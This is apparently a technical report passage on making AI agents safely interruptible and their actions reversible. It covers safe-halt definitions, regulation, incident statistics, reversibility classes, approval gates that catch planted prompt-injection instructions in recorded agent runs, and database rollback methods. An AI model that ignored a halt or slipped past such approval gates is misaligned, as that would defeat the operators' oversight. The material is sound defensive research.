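Suppose an agent is migrating the rental firm's database, which means changing how it is organised. The agent renames the column that holds each customer's weekly rate, and its next step is to install a version of the booking software that uses the new name. If someone halts the agent between these two steps, every booking fails because the current software still uses the old name. Bookings would have kept working if the agent had been halted before the first step or after the second.

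Halting an agent partway through a payment can cause the firm to pay twice. Suppose an agent sends a customer a refund of 600 euros and is about to record it in the firm's ledger when the operator halts it. The money has gone, but the ledger shows that the firm still owes it. The next morning a clerk, or a restarted copy of the agent, finds no record of a refund and sends another 600 euros. If the agent had first written a ledger entry marked "pending", that entry would have remained after the halt, and the clerk could have checked it with the payment provider.

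Engineers in other fields know this problem well. Perez describes chemical plants in which the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Operators shut such plants down in a fixed order. Machinery standards distinguish cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power. Escalators have a gentle stop for ordinary use because the emergency stop can injure riders.

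Software needs both an ordinary halt and an emergency halt. A script that is deleting the wrong files should stop at once, since deleting some of them is better than deleting them all. A database migration interrupted between two paired steps should finish the pair or return to its start. An operator can't reliably tell which case applies in the few seconds available, so someone has to decide beforehand which steps belong together. The ordinary halt can then wait until the current group of steps is complete, while the emergency halt takes effect immediately. Waiting lengthens the stopping time, which is tolerable only if the groups are short.

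Under the rule accompanying Munirathinam's halt notice, a conforming agent should complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state" and then report. The model has to judge what that step is, and the OpenAI models in the health check completed everything. The enforcing code, by contrast, always ends the loop, and would do so even if that left a payment without its ledger entry.

Operating systems combine the two approaches. On Linux, an administrator can send a process a signal to finish up and exit, then, if it is still running after some seconds, send another that it can't handle or ignore. The operator of an agent could similarly ask it to tidy up by a fixed deadline, then force the loop and its sub-processes to end if they are still running.

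### What counts as a safe halt

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act says that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it. The Act calls for a stop button, or a similar procedure, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez notes that it doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. For an agent, one workable definition is that a halt is safe when all of the following hold:

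- Nothing the agent started is still running, queued or scheduled, unless a person has decided to let it finish.
- Every task the agent began is complete, undone, or on a list of unfinished work that is detailed enough for someone to finish or undo it.
- The agent's credentials no longer work, and nothing will restart its program automatically.
- The logs have survived.

Under this definition, the halted database migration and the refund with no ledger entry are unsafe, while the refund with a pending entry is safe. A halt can be safe before the firm has put everything right. If the agent has already sent 300 wrong emails, sending corrections is compensation, which comes after the halt.

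The Act's requirement is binding, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it. The provider has to build the means of stopping, and the organisation using the system has to assign the overseer. According to Perez, no public authority can operate the stop, and the Act doesn't set the conditions for starting the system again. Article 14(4)(e) concerns the state of the system and doesn't mention effects that have already reached other systems, so a halt could satisfy the text while the mail provider was still sending the emails.

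The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI-safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has a companion report on agents. The report is guidance without legal force, but it isn't limited to high-risk uses. It includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing agents. Under a separate principle on human oversight, organisations should use an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to choose when people must make the decision. This principle covers an action's effects outside the agent, which Article 14(4)(e) leaves out.

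Bengio and colleagues also note that their report doesn't cover how to retire an agent, and they recommend research on revoking its credentials, ending its sub-agents and background tasks, and preserving audit evidence. An operator has to take much the same steps after an emergency halt.

Other rules add little. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation; the other four apply to a service or someone's use of it. None provides for halting an agent in several places at once. One of the more practical texts is a company standard, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, which requires developers to describe a rollback plan and how they would turn features off, including how long each would take to reach every endpoint. That time is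 part of the time needed to deliver a halt.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Its May 2026 edition contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop a coding scheme and applied it to the other 1,400, then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system.

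Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a stop button, accounted for only 32. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but the technology or the legal authority was missing.

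Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each read the same reports on every incident without seeing the other's answers. They agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, if anything, and in 60 percent on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements, some by rules fixed in advance and others case by case. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed five. The main result doesn't depend on the contested cases. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 percent had no stop.

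The larger problem is that the 80 percent can't be read as the failure rate of attempts to stop AI systems, since in many incidents nobody tried. The database also leaves out many successful stops, because an agent that somebody halts in time rarely becomes a reported incident. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop, so the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 is an incident with no stop, although it was over before anyone could have ordered one.

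The incidents provide even less evidence about agents that delete files or send money, since most involve deepfakes, misinformation or biased decisions. Perez classed only 120 as involving agents, a category that includes self-driving cars and robots, and 81 of those caused physical harm. Someone or something stopped the system in 32 percent of the 120, compared with 18 percent of incidents involving the least autonomous systems. In 35 of the agent incidents, a stop was possible but missing. The missing part was technical in 30 of these, only six of which involved software agents.

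## What makes a digital action reversible

After an agent stops, someone has to deal with the effects of its actions, some of which are much easier to undo than others. Automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal, has a precise definition of a reversible action. That definition is a useful start but leaves out much of what makes an agent's work hard to undo.

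### The definition used in automated planning

In planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions returns the world to the state it was in before. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, studied a broad version of this definition. It fits on one line:

π[a[s]] = s

Here s is the state before the action, a is the action and π is the sequence that undoes it. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of loading a package onto a truck, which can be undone by unloading it, for any package and any truck.

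The sequence of actions that reverses a change may depend on the starting state, but a software undo command is usually one fixed procedure. Suppose an agent sets Ana Silva's weekly rate to 240 euros. If the old rate was 260, setting it to 260 undoes the change, but if it was 250, that makes a second mistake. The database looks the same after the change in both cases, so it doesn't show which rate to restore. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the general rule. If an action changes something that its preconditions did not fix, different starting states can become the same state, and no single plan is guaranteed to restore them all. The firm can avoid this by logging old values, or by using a command that changes the rate to 240 only if it is currently 260.

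Morak and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an action is reversible if the user may describe the relevant states with any sentence of first-order logic. With a fixed set of objects, the check is always possible but can take an extremely large amount of computation.

The definition is sometimes stricter than anyone needs. NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation, noted in conference slides that starting a virtual machine (a simulated computer, often rented) does not reverse stopping it, because the machine can lose its ID, network address and creation time. An administrator who only wants to restore the number of web servers can ignore the creation time, but a program that has stored the old address will fail to connect. The computer scientist Ingo Weber proposed checking cloud operations against a model of their effects, so that software could warn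 administrators before they ran an operation they couldn't undo.

Canonaco and colleagues add costs to the definition. In their example, a shopping agent can search for an item, add it to a cart, remove it, place an order, cancel an order that hasn't shipped or return one that has. Returning an item costs 10 units and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart is cheap to undo, because one further action is always enough. Undoing an order means getting back to a cart with the item in it:

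- If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches and adds the item again, which costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- If it has shipped, the agent returns it, searches and adds the item again, which costs 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

The agent can't control whether the order has shipped, so it has to allow for 12. Even 12 may not be enough, because the item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it, and the agent must then search again, possibly many times. If every possible outcome occurs eventually, the agent will succeed, but the total cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could act alone when the worst-case cost of recovery has an acceptable limit, and otherwise ask a person.

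In a test on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, the method found a way to undo 383 of them within a limited number of steps, even in the worst case. For another 506, it found a way that was certain to work eventually but could take any number of steps. Those 506 are weak evidence of how common such open-ended reversals are, because 504 of them come from a single set of problems. The method showed 158 actions to be irreversible and could not classify 813.

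Even with costs added, the model has a single agent that may take any listed action at any time, in a world that nobody else is changing or watching. An operator also has to know who can undo an action, for how long, and who has already seen the result.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, deal with most of these omissions. By their standard, exact restoration requires all of the following:

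- A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the earlier state in full.
- The party responsible for the action can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may contain all the old values without letting anyone restore them. PocketOS had a similar problem, because only Railway could restore the deleted volume from the offsite copy, so the deletion was reversible for Railway but not for PocketOS.

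Whether an action is reversible can also change with time. If a customer has 48 hours to cancel a deletion, it becomes permanent after that unless a backup survives. The three requirements don't include a deadline, but Waghmare and Sufi's record for a tool can, and an operator who relies on a saved copy has to state how long the copy will last.

Exact restoration is often unnecessary, because a refund or a correction may be good enough. It is therefore reasonable to call an action irreversible only if the responsible party can neither undo its effects nor acceptably compensate for them with the means available, including money, time and permissions.

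### Classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five Reversibility Classes. The examples below apply them to the rental firm.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Reading the rate sheet | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Editing the rate sheet after saving a private copy | Act, then notify |
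| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ordering tyres that the firm can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing an employee's access, which only an administrator can restore | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Emailing the customer list to a stranger | Never act alone |

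R4 includes much of what Gray called "real actions". R3 is less uniform because it covers every change to access rights, credentials or the availability of a service, as well as actions that need outside help to reverse. Those actions are irreversible in practice if the help doesn't come.

A class assumes that the call does what was requested, so it doesn't account for a faulty tool. Ordinary code assigns the class without using a language model. The code looks up the tool in a registry, and a tool that isn't there gets R4. For a registered tool, the code starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect, and rules can then lower it for narrowly described safe uses. The rules have to be narrow because a call can look safe and still change data. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that modifies the database.

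An operator can also lower a call's class to R1 by arranging to save the earlier state first. If the system can't confirm the copy, the call returns to its original class. A copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, because it doesn't erase what the recipient learned. The operator has to provide both the copy and the means of restoring it, since the classifier does neither.

### Hard cases

Suppose the firm's agent publishes a wrong price on a public page and deletes the post a minute later. Deleting it returns the page to its earlier state, which satisfies the planning definition of reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi class the post as R4 because its purpose was to deliver content to outsiders, and some of them may have read it. The class applies even if nobody read it, because it has to be settled before the agent posts, when no one can know whether anyone will.

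*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a worse version, called phantom compensation. A firm sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the firm then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works, but the supplier's action still stands, and the agent's software can't reverse it and may never detect it. The only dependable protection is to control when outsiders can see the offer.

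It isn't always clear what counts as a disclosure. Changing a support ticket may automatically email everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi rate such a change by whether the operator can recover the ticket, and they acknowledge that a reviewer who also counted the email might choose a higher class.

A shared file causes a different difficulty. An agent edits it, a colleague makes a further edit, and the operator then restores the copy saved before the agent started. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four small test files:

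| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Different paragraph | Original restored, colleague's work lost | No change made | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Same line | Original restored, colleague's work lost | No change made | No change made |

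A three-way merge uses the saved copy to separate the agent's changes from the colleague's. The results were the same for all four files. When the researchers made it impossible to save a copy, the system did not apply the agent's edit.

By the planning definition, restoring the file to its state before the agent touched it was a perfect undo, even though it destroyed the colleague's work. An operator would normally want the file as it would have been if the agent had never touched it, including the colleague's work. If the colleague's edit builds on the agent's mistake, it may be unclear what that version would contain, and a person has to decide what to keep.

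The same thing happened with SQLite, a database engine that keeps its data in a single file. Dropping (deleting) a table that an agent had just created normally returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table had used the AUTOINCREMENT option, which stops SQLite from reusing row numbers, the drop left behind an empty internal table for counters, which few users would notice. In another trial, someone added a row to the new table before the drop. The database then matched its original state, but the row was lost. A test for exact restoration would therefore flag the harmless leftover table and miss the lost data.

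In the version-control system Git, whether an undo command works can depend heavily on circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts saving a new version (a commit) in R1 because a soft reset returns the branch to the previous version. In their tests this worked for an ordinary commit, but not fully for one that completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. The reset restored the files and the branch but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. Someone who then committed the files again would create what looked like an ordinary commit, with no link to the second line. When a contributor had made another commit after the agent's, the reset removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

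An agent that reads a secret changes nothing, so no further action is needed to restore the original state, and reading is R0. But the secret is now in the conversation, which the program sends to the model's provider and may also write to a log. The firm can make an exposed password useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a customer's date of birth. Waghmare and Sufi address this with a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination. This can prevent a further leak, but it doesn't affect the copy the provider already has.

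The right class can vary even for a single button. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into test pages, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium 158 and Firefox 160 brought back unsaved text in a plain text box, while Safari 18.5 returned an empty box. None of the three recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting, but all three recovered text that the page had been saving locally. The differences may not come from the browsers alone, because Waghmare and Sufi ran Safari on an ordinary desktop and the other two without a visible window. Their registry puts closing a tab in R3.

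### How far the labels agree

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance:

| | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 333 | 31 | 18 | 39 | 115 |
| Share of the registry | 62.1% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in R4. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so this shows only that the code follows them.

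MCP already has its own labels, called annotations. In a 2026 post on its official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four yes-or-no hints that the supplier of a tool can attach to it:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
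| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

Whether an action can be reversed doesn't depend only on whether it is destructive. Sending an email isn't destructive, because it only adds something, but the sender can't take it back. Overwriting a file is destructive, but the file may be fully restorable from a saved copy. Trofimov and Novikov, who studied the annotations of 98,291 MCP tools, conclude that the annotations can't fully express any of the properties needed for safe recovery, such as whether an effect can wait for approval or which action would compensate for it. They also argue that no single scale can capture these properties. For example, deleting the same record twice is no worse than deleting it once, while adding 10 euros to a balance twice is a mistake, even though the addition is easier to reverse.

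To compare the two kinds of label, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches external systems became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not, so no combination of hints produces R2. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 had a translated class that differed from the registry's, higher for 85 and lower for 33.

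If a gate asked a person about every tool rated R2 or higher, it would treat 61 tools differently depending on whether it used the hints or the registry. Using the hints, it would ask about 41 tools that it would let through using the registry. It would also let through 20 that it would otherwise ask about, including 14 that the registry rates R4. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, so these figures only count disagreements.

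Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Even the matches are weak evidence that the registry's labels are right, because Sufi is one of its two authors and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches.

The review deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowers the overall match rate. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the rate from 51 percent to about 74 percent. Most of the disagreement is in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools labelled R1 to R3. For R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking, only one of 31 ratings matched, and Sufi rated the other 30 tools higher.

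If an operator's gate prompts at R2 and above, replacing the registry's labels with Sufi's would add prompts for 36 of the 148 tools and remove them for two. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. The answers depend on the workplace and can't be determined from a tool's name. An operator who adopts someone else's labels also adopts their assumptions about backups and permissions. It would be safer to use the registry as a first draft, then test the undo for each tool the agent will have.

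Information from a tool's supplier isn't a safe guide to whether the tool's actions are reversible. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools had no annotations, because suppliers annotated either every tool on a server or none. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 9.93 percent of tools had descriptions that didn't match their code, and that 35 percent of servers had at least one such tool. Under MCP's rules, programs that run agents must distrust annotations from servers they have no reason to trust, since a tool labeled read-only can still delete files.

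Few programs now rely on the hints. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the default settings of 41 open-source programs and toolkits for running agents. Only one, the command-line version of Codex, used the hints to decide whether to ask the user. In 39 of the other 40, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Wrong hints therefore do limited damage today, but they would do much more if programs began using them to skip approval.

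### Approval counts in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often a gate based on their classes would interrupt people. They checked where different gates would have required approval in 2,158 recorded runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from two collections of test tasks, AgentDojo and tau-squared-bench. In 949 runs, someone had planted a malicious instruction in the material the agent read, and the other 1,209 were harmless. The researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs.

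| Gate | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Asks about everything except reading | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with files copied first where possible | 1,903 | 29 |

The gate based on such classes produced nine more prompts than the simple gate that requires approval for everything except reading, even though the classes are meant to reduce prompts by letting an agent make restorable changes without asking. The class-based gate stopped more than a fifth of all calls in the harmless runs. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the two gates produced the same number of prompts in every run. Saving copies removed only one prompt from the harmless runs, because few of the agents' changes were edits to private files.

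The session guard stopped 11 more attack actions than the simple gate, all because of how it treats web pages. An agent can leak data by putting it in the address of a page it requests, so the session guard asks the user before such requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these requests as ordinary reading, the guard stopped 18 attack actions, the same number as the simple gate. The counts also come from old recordings, so they don't account for how a refusal would have changed what the agent did next, or for a tired user who might have approved the attack. POLAR, a different kind of gate, doesn't depend on labels written in advance, because it looks for an action that would undo a call before allowing the call.

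### How often agents act irreversibly

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public API are irreversible, and gives emailing a customer as an example. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one, using the instructions and conversation that came with it. In that sample, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 calls.

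This is far below the 21.5 percent of registry tools in R4, but that figure counts tools and this one counts calls. Sampling calls gives extra weight to long jobs. A coding agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before it sends a message, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

Claude also had to judge each call without seeing the system the call acted on. The conversation may not show whether a deleted volume has an offsite backup or whether anyone has read a page since it was edited. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but it couldn't tell real actions from tests. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since moved into more kinds of work, so the current rate may differ.

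Small rates add up over a long task. If each action has a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that 100 actions include at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The chance is about 55 percent, and it passes 50 percent at the 87th action. The share of such tasks that go wrong is likely lower, because the user probably wanted most of the irreversible actions.

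Assuming that actions are independent is unrealistic because the kind of action depends on the task. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks of 100 actions each, and 800 of the 100,000 actions are irreversible. Spread at random, they would affect about 550 tasks. But if they were all emails from 20 mailing jobs that sent 40 each, only 2 percent of the tasks would include an irreversible action. Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. If every task took 125 actions and only the last, an email, was irreversible, the share of irreversible actions would still be 0.8 percent, yet every task would include one. Anthropic had no reliable way to group calls into tasks, so its data can't show which pattern is more accurate. An operator can find out by counting irreversible actions per task in the agent's own logs.

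### Reversibility and severity

Severity is how much harm an effect does, and reversibility is how much of the effect the responsible party can take back. An agent that emails "Thank you, we have received your form" to the wrong customer can't take the email back, but the mistake does almost no harm. Under a strict reading of R4, a person would still have to approve every such email. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present their classes as an addition to limits based on severity and permission.

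Refunding a mistaken charge may not undo the harm it caused. Suppose a rental firm's agent charges a customer's card for a 2,000-euro deposit that the customer doesn't owe. The firm refunds the full amount ten days later, and its books show no loss. By then, the customer's rent payment has failed and their landlord has begun to evict them. If the firm had returned the money on the same day, before the rent was due, the customer could have paid on time.

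## Rollback and holding outside effects until commit

When an action's effects can't be reversed, it is safer to delay the action until the rest of the work has succeeded. A late refund, for example, can't reverse an eviction. Database designers had settled on this rule by 1981. A database can restore its own records from a log, but it should delay any effect it couldn't undo. Several research systems from 2026 apply the same rule to agents. These systems can be very reliable, but only if someone has correctly labelled each effect beforehand and the agent can work without the results of delayed actions until the end.

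### Undoing a half-finished transfer

Suppose the rental firm keeps customers' deposits in one account and its own money in another, and it moves 600 euros from the first to the second. Gray, McJones and colleagues (1981), in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, describe how System R, an experimental IBM database of the 1970s, handled such transfers. In simplified form, a transfer that fails halfway goes like this:

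1. The database writes a log record: "deposits, old value 5,000, new value 4,400".
2. It changes the deposits balance to 4,400.
3. It writes a second log record: "own money, old value 1,200, new value 1,800".
4. The power fails before it changes the second balance.

The two accounts now hold 5,600 euros between them instead of 6,200. When the database restarts, it finds no commit record for the transfer, so it reads the transfer's log records from last to first and restores each old value. The second account already holds 1,200, so writing 1,200 again changes nothing, and the deposits balance goes back to 5,000. If the power had failed after the commit record reached the disk, the database would have used the new values to finish the transfer.

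The database must write each log record to disk before the change it describes, a rule known as write-ahead logging. If it changed the balance first and crashed before writing the log record, the disk would hold no record that the account had held 5,000. The database reads the log backwards because a transaction may change the same balance twice, say from 5,000 to 4,400 and then to 4,300. Undoing the later change first restores the balance to 5,000, while undoing the earlier one first would leave it at 4,400.

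As with a shared file, restoring the old value would erase any later change, such as a 300-euro deposit that a customer paid during the transfer. System R prevented this by locking each balance until the transaction ended. That is practical for a transfer that takes a second, but not for an agent that works all afternoon. For long tasks, Gray suggested logging the difference instead of the old value. The undo would then add 600 to the current balance, which would preserve the customer's deposit. Adding 600 twice would be a mistake, so the database needs a way to check whether it has already applied the undo. Gray noted that nobody knew how far this method would work beyond addition and subtraction.

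### Gray's three types of action

A log can restore only what the database itself can write to. Gray therefore sorted actions into three types:

- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undo.
- Protected actions, such as changing a customer's record, are ones that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts.
- Real actions, such as dispensing cash, are ones that nobody can undo.

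Gray illustrated logging with the myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on the way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string let Theseus undo his journey but not his killing of the Minotaur.

Gray's rule is that a real action must wait until the transaction has committed. When the program asks for cash, the database only writes the request in its log. If the transaction aborts, no cash comes out. If it commits, the recovery system reads the list of postponed requests and carries them out for the first time. Holding an effect in this way until a decision to commit or discard it is called staging. (The word has nothing to do with the test copy of a system that PocketOS called staging.)

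System R did not hold messages until commit. In Gray and colleagues' sample program, the message "TRANSFER DONE" comes just before the command to commit. If the system crashed between the two, a clerk would see a confirmation of a transfer that the database was about to undo. Gray and colleagues called the omission "a major design error" and wrote that the system should have logged messages and delivered them as part of the commit.

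Waiting for the commit doesn't ensure that an action happens exactly once. Suppose the power fails just as the database sends the command to dispense the cash. After the restart, the log shows that the transaction committed but not whether the cash came out. Repeating the request might pay the customer twice, and skipping it might leave them unpaid. Gray's solution was to number each postponed action so that the system could discard repeats. This works only if the recipient keeps track of the numbers, which some payment services do but ordinary email does not. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found the same problem in software for running agents. If the software makes a payment and crashes before saving its progress, it may pay again after restarting. If it saves its progress first and then crashes, the payment may never happen.

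### The output commit problem

A single database commits when the commit record reaches the disk, but work spread over several computers may have no single moment of commit. Suppose one of a bank's computers approves withdrawals and another operates the cash machines. The first approves a request, and the second dispenses the money. The first then crashes and restarts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) made before the request, so it has no record of the approval. The second can return to an earlier checkpoint to match, but the customer already has the cash.

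Computers inside a system can all return to an earlier state together, but printers, cash machines and people can't. Before the system sends anything to them, it must therefore be sure that it will never roll back past that point. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls this the output commit problem. The system could make a new checkpoint before every output, but that would slow it down. It could instead log every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message. A computer that crashes can then start from an old checkpoint, replay the logged events in their original order and reach the state it was in before the crash.

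Writing each message to disk before acting on it would slow the whole system down. The patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* (Strom and Yemini, 1987) describes a way to avoid most of this delay by making only the outputs that leave the system wait. The computers act on messages immediately and write them to disk in the background. Each message carries a list of the latest event it depends on from each computer. An instruction to dispense cash might depend on the twelfth message to the approving computer and the fifth message to the computer that runs the cash machines. The system releases the instruction only when both messages are on disk. If the approving computer crashes before then, the other computer rolls back and drops the instruction, which has not yet left the system.

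Strom and Yemini realised that an acknowledgement is also an output. If the system acknowledges a message from an outside device and then loses the message in a crash, the device would not normally send it again. They proposed an early acknowledgement that the message had arrived and a later one that the device could delete its copy.

This method assumes that a program will do the same thing again if it starts from the same state and receives the same messages. Agents break this assumption because a language model may produce a different request each time. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint made before the payment. It may word the second payment request differently, so the payment service treats it as new and pays again. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that this happened in experiments, where altered requests got past checks for duplicates. It proposes using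 a small language model to compare the meaning of each irreversible call after a restart with what the agent did before. Few researchers have dealt with such problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

The delay also has a different purpose for agents. Strom and Yemini's system held an output back because a crash might erase the work behind it, and could release the output once the log was safely stored, whether or not sending it was a good idea. With an agent, the main worry is that the action itself is wrong, or that a later step will fail and make it wrong. An agent's email should therefore wait until the log is safely stored, the rest of the task has succeeded and, ideally, someone or something has checked it.

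### Booking a trip with Atomix

In 1981, Gray used a travel agent as an example of work that did not fit into an ordinary transaction, because airlines and hotels each commit their own part. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example. An agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation to the customer. If the flight reservation fails, the customer should not receive the email, and the firm should not keep paying for the hotel.

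Atomix is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, about 17 lines of code that state which resources a call touches and what kind of effect it has. The main classes are:

| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Reserving a hotel | The call runs, and the agent gets the hotel's real answer | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it, and the hotel may charge a fee |
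| Bufferable | Saving travel notes to a file | Atomix keeps the change and returns a placeholder | Atomix saves the file | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Emailing the customer | Atomix keeps the email and returns a placeholder | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards the email |

The trip then goes through these stages:

1. The agent makes the three reservations and receives real confirmations.
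2. It calls the email tool. Atomix holds the email and replies that it is in a queue.
3. When every call has returned, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) seals the transaction, which means that nothing more may join it. If a late effect turns up anyway, Atomix aborts the whole transaction.
4. Atomix tests whether the transaction may commit.
5. If it may, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final.

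If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels whatever the agent has already reserved, starting with the most recent, and discards the email. The hotel has still received a booking and a cancellation. If it charges a fee, Atomix reports the fee as left over instead of recording a clean abort.

The test in stage 4 matters when several agents work at once. Its condition is:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T), for every resource r that transaction T has read or changed

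Atomix numbers pieces of work in order, and e(T) is the highest number among T's reads and effects. Each resource, such as a hotel booking, has a counter called its frontier. The orchestrator may raise the booking's frontier to 9, for example, only when every transaction numbered below 9 that touches the booking has committed or aborted. The condition therefore means that all earlier work on anything T depends on has finished.

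Suppose transaction 7 is moving a hotel stay from May to June while another agent, running transaction 9, has read the May dates and is preparing a reminder email for the same guest. The email has to wait because the booking's frontier can't reach 9 until transaction 7 has finished. When transaction 7 commits, Atomix finds that the dates have changed since the second agent read them, so it aborts transaction 9 and schedules a retry. The guest receives one reminder, with the June dates. Transactions on other bookings continue in the meantime. An agent working alone hardly ever waits at this stage, because there is no earlier work to wait for.

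### How well Atomix worked

Mohammadi and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones in two main tests. In the first, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attempted 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop while the researchers made tool calls fail at random. They counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes behind. In the second, they aborted 500 transactions for five reasons. Each transaction included an email, and they counted how many emails were still sent.

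| Method | Clean successes with 30% of calls failing | Emails released from 500 aborted transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 53% | 200 |
| Compensating afterwards (a saga) | 7% | 400 |
| Reserving first, then confirming | 3% | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 |

Two other methods, which the table leaves out, had clean success rates of 3 and 7 percent. Every method in the email test delivered all 500 emails from transactions that were supposed to commit, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking every email.

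In the first test, Atomix and restarting from a checkpoint differed by only one task, 17 against 16. They were also statistically tied in a larger run of 114 trials with a 10 percent fault rate, at 59 and 54 percent. Atomix did better on duplicate emails, because the checkpoint method restarted the work and sent the email again when a tool failed or timed out.

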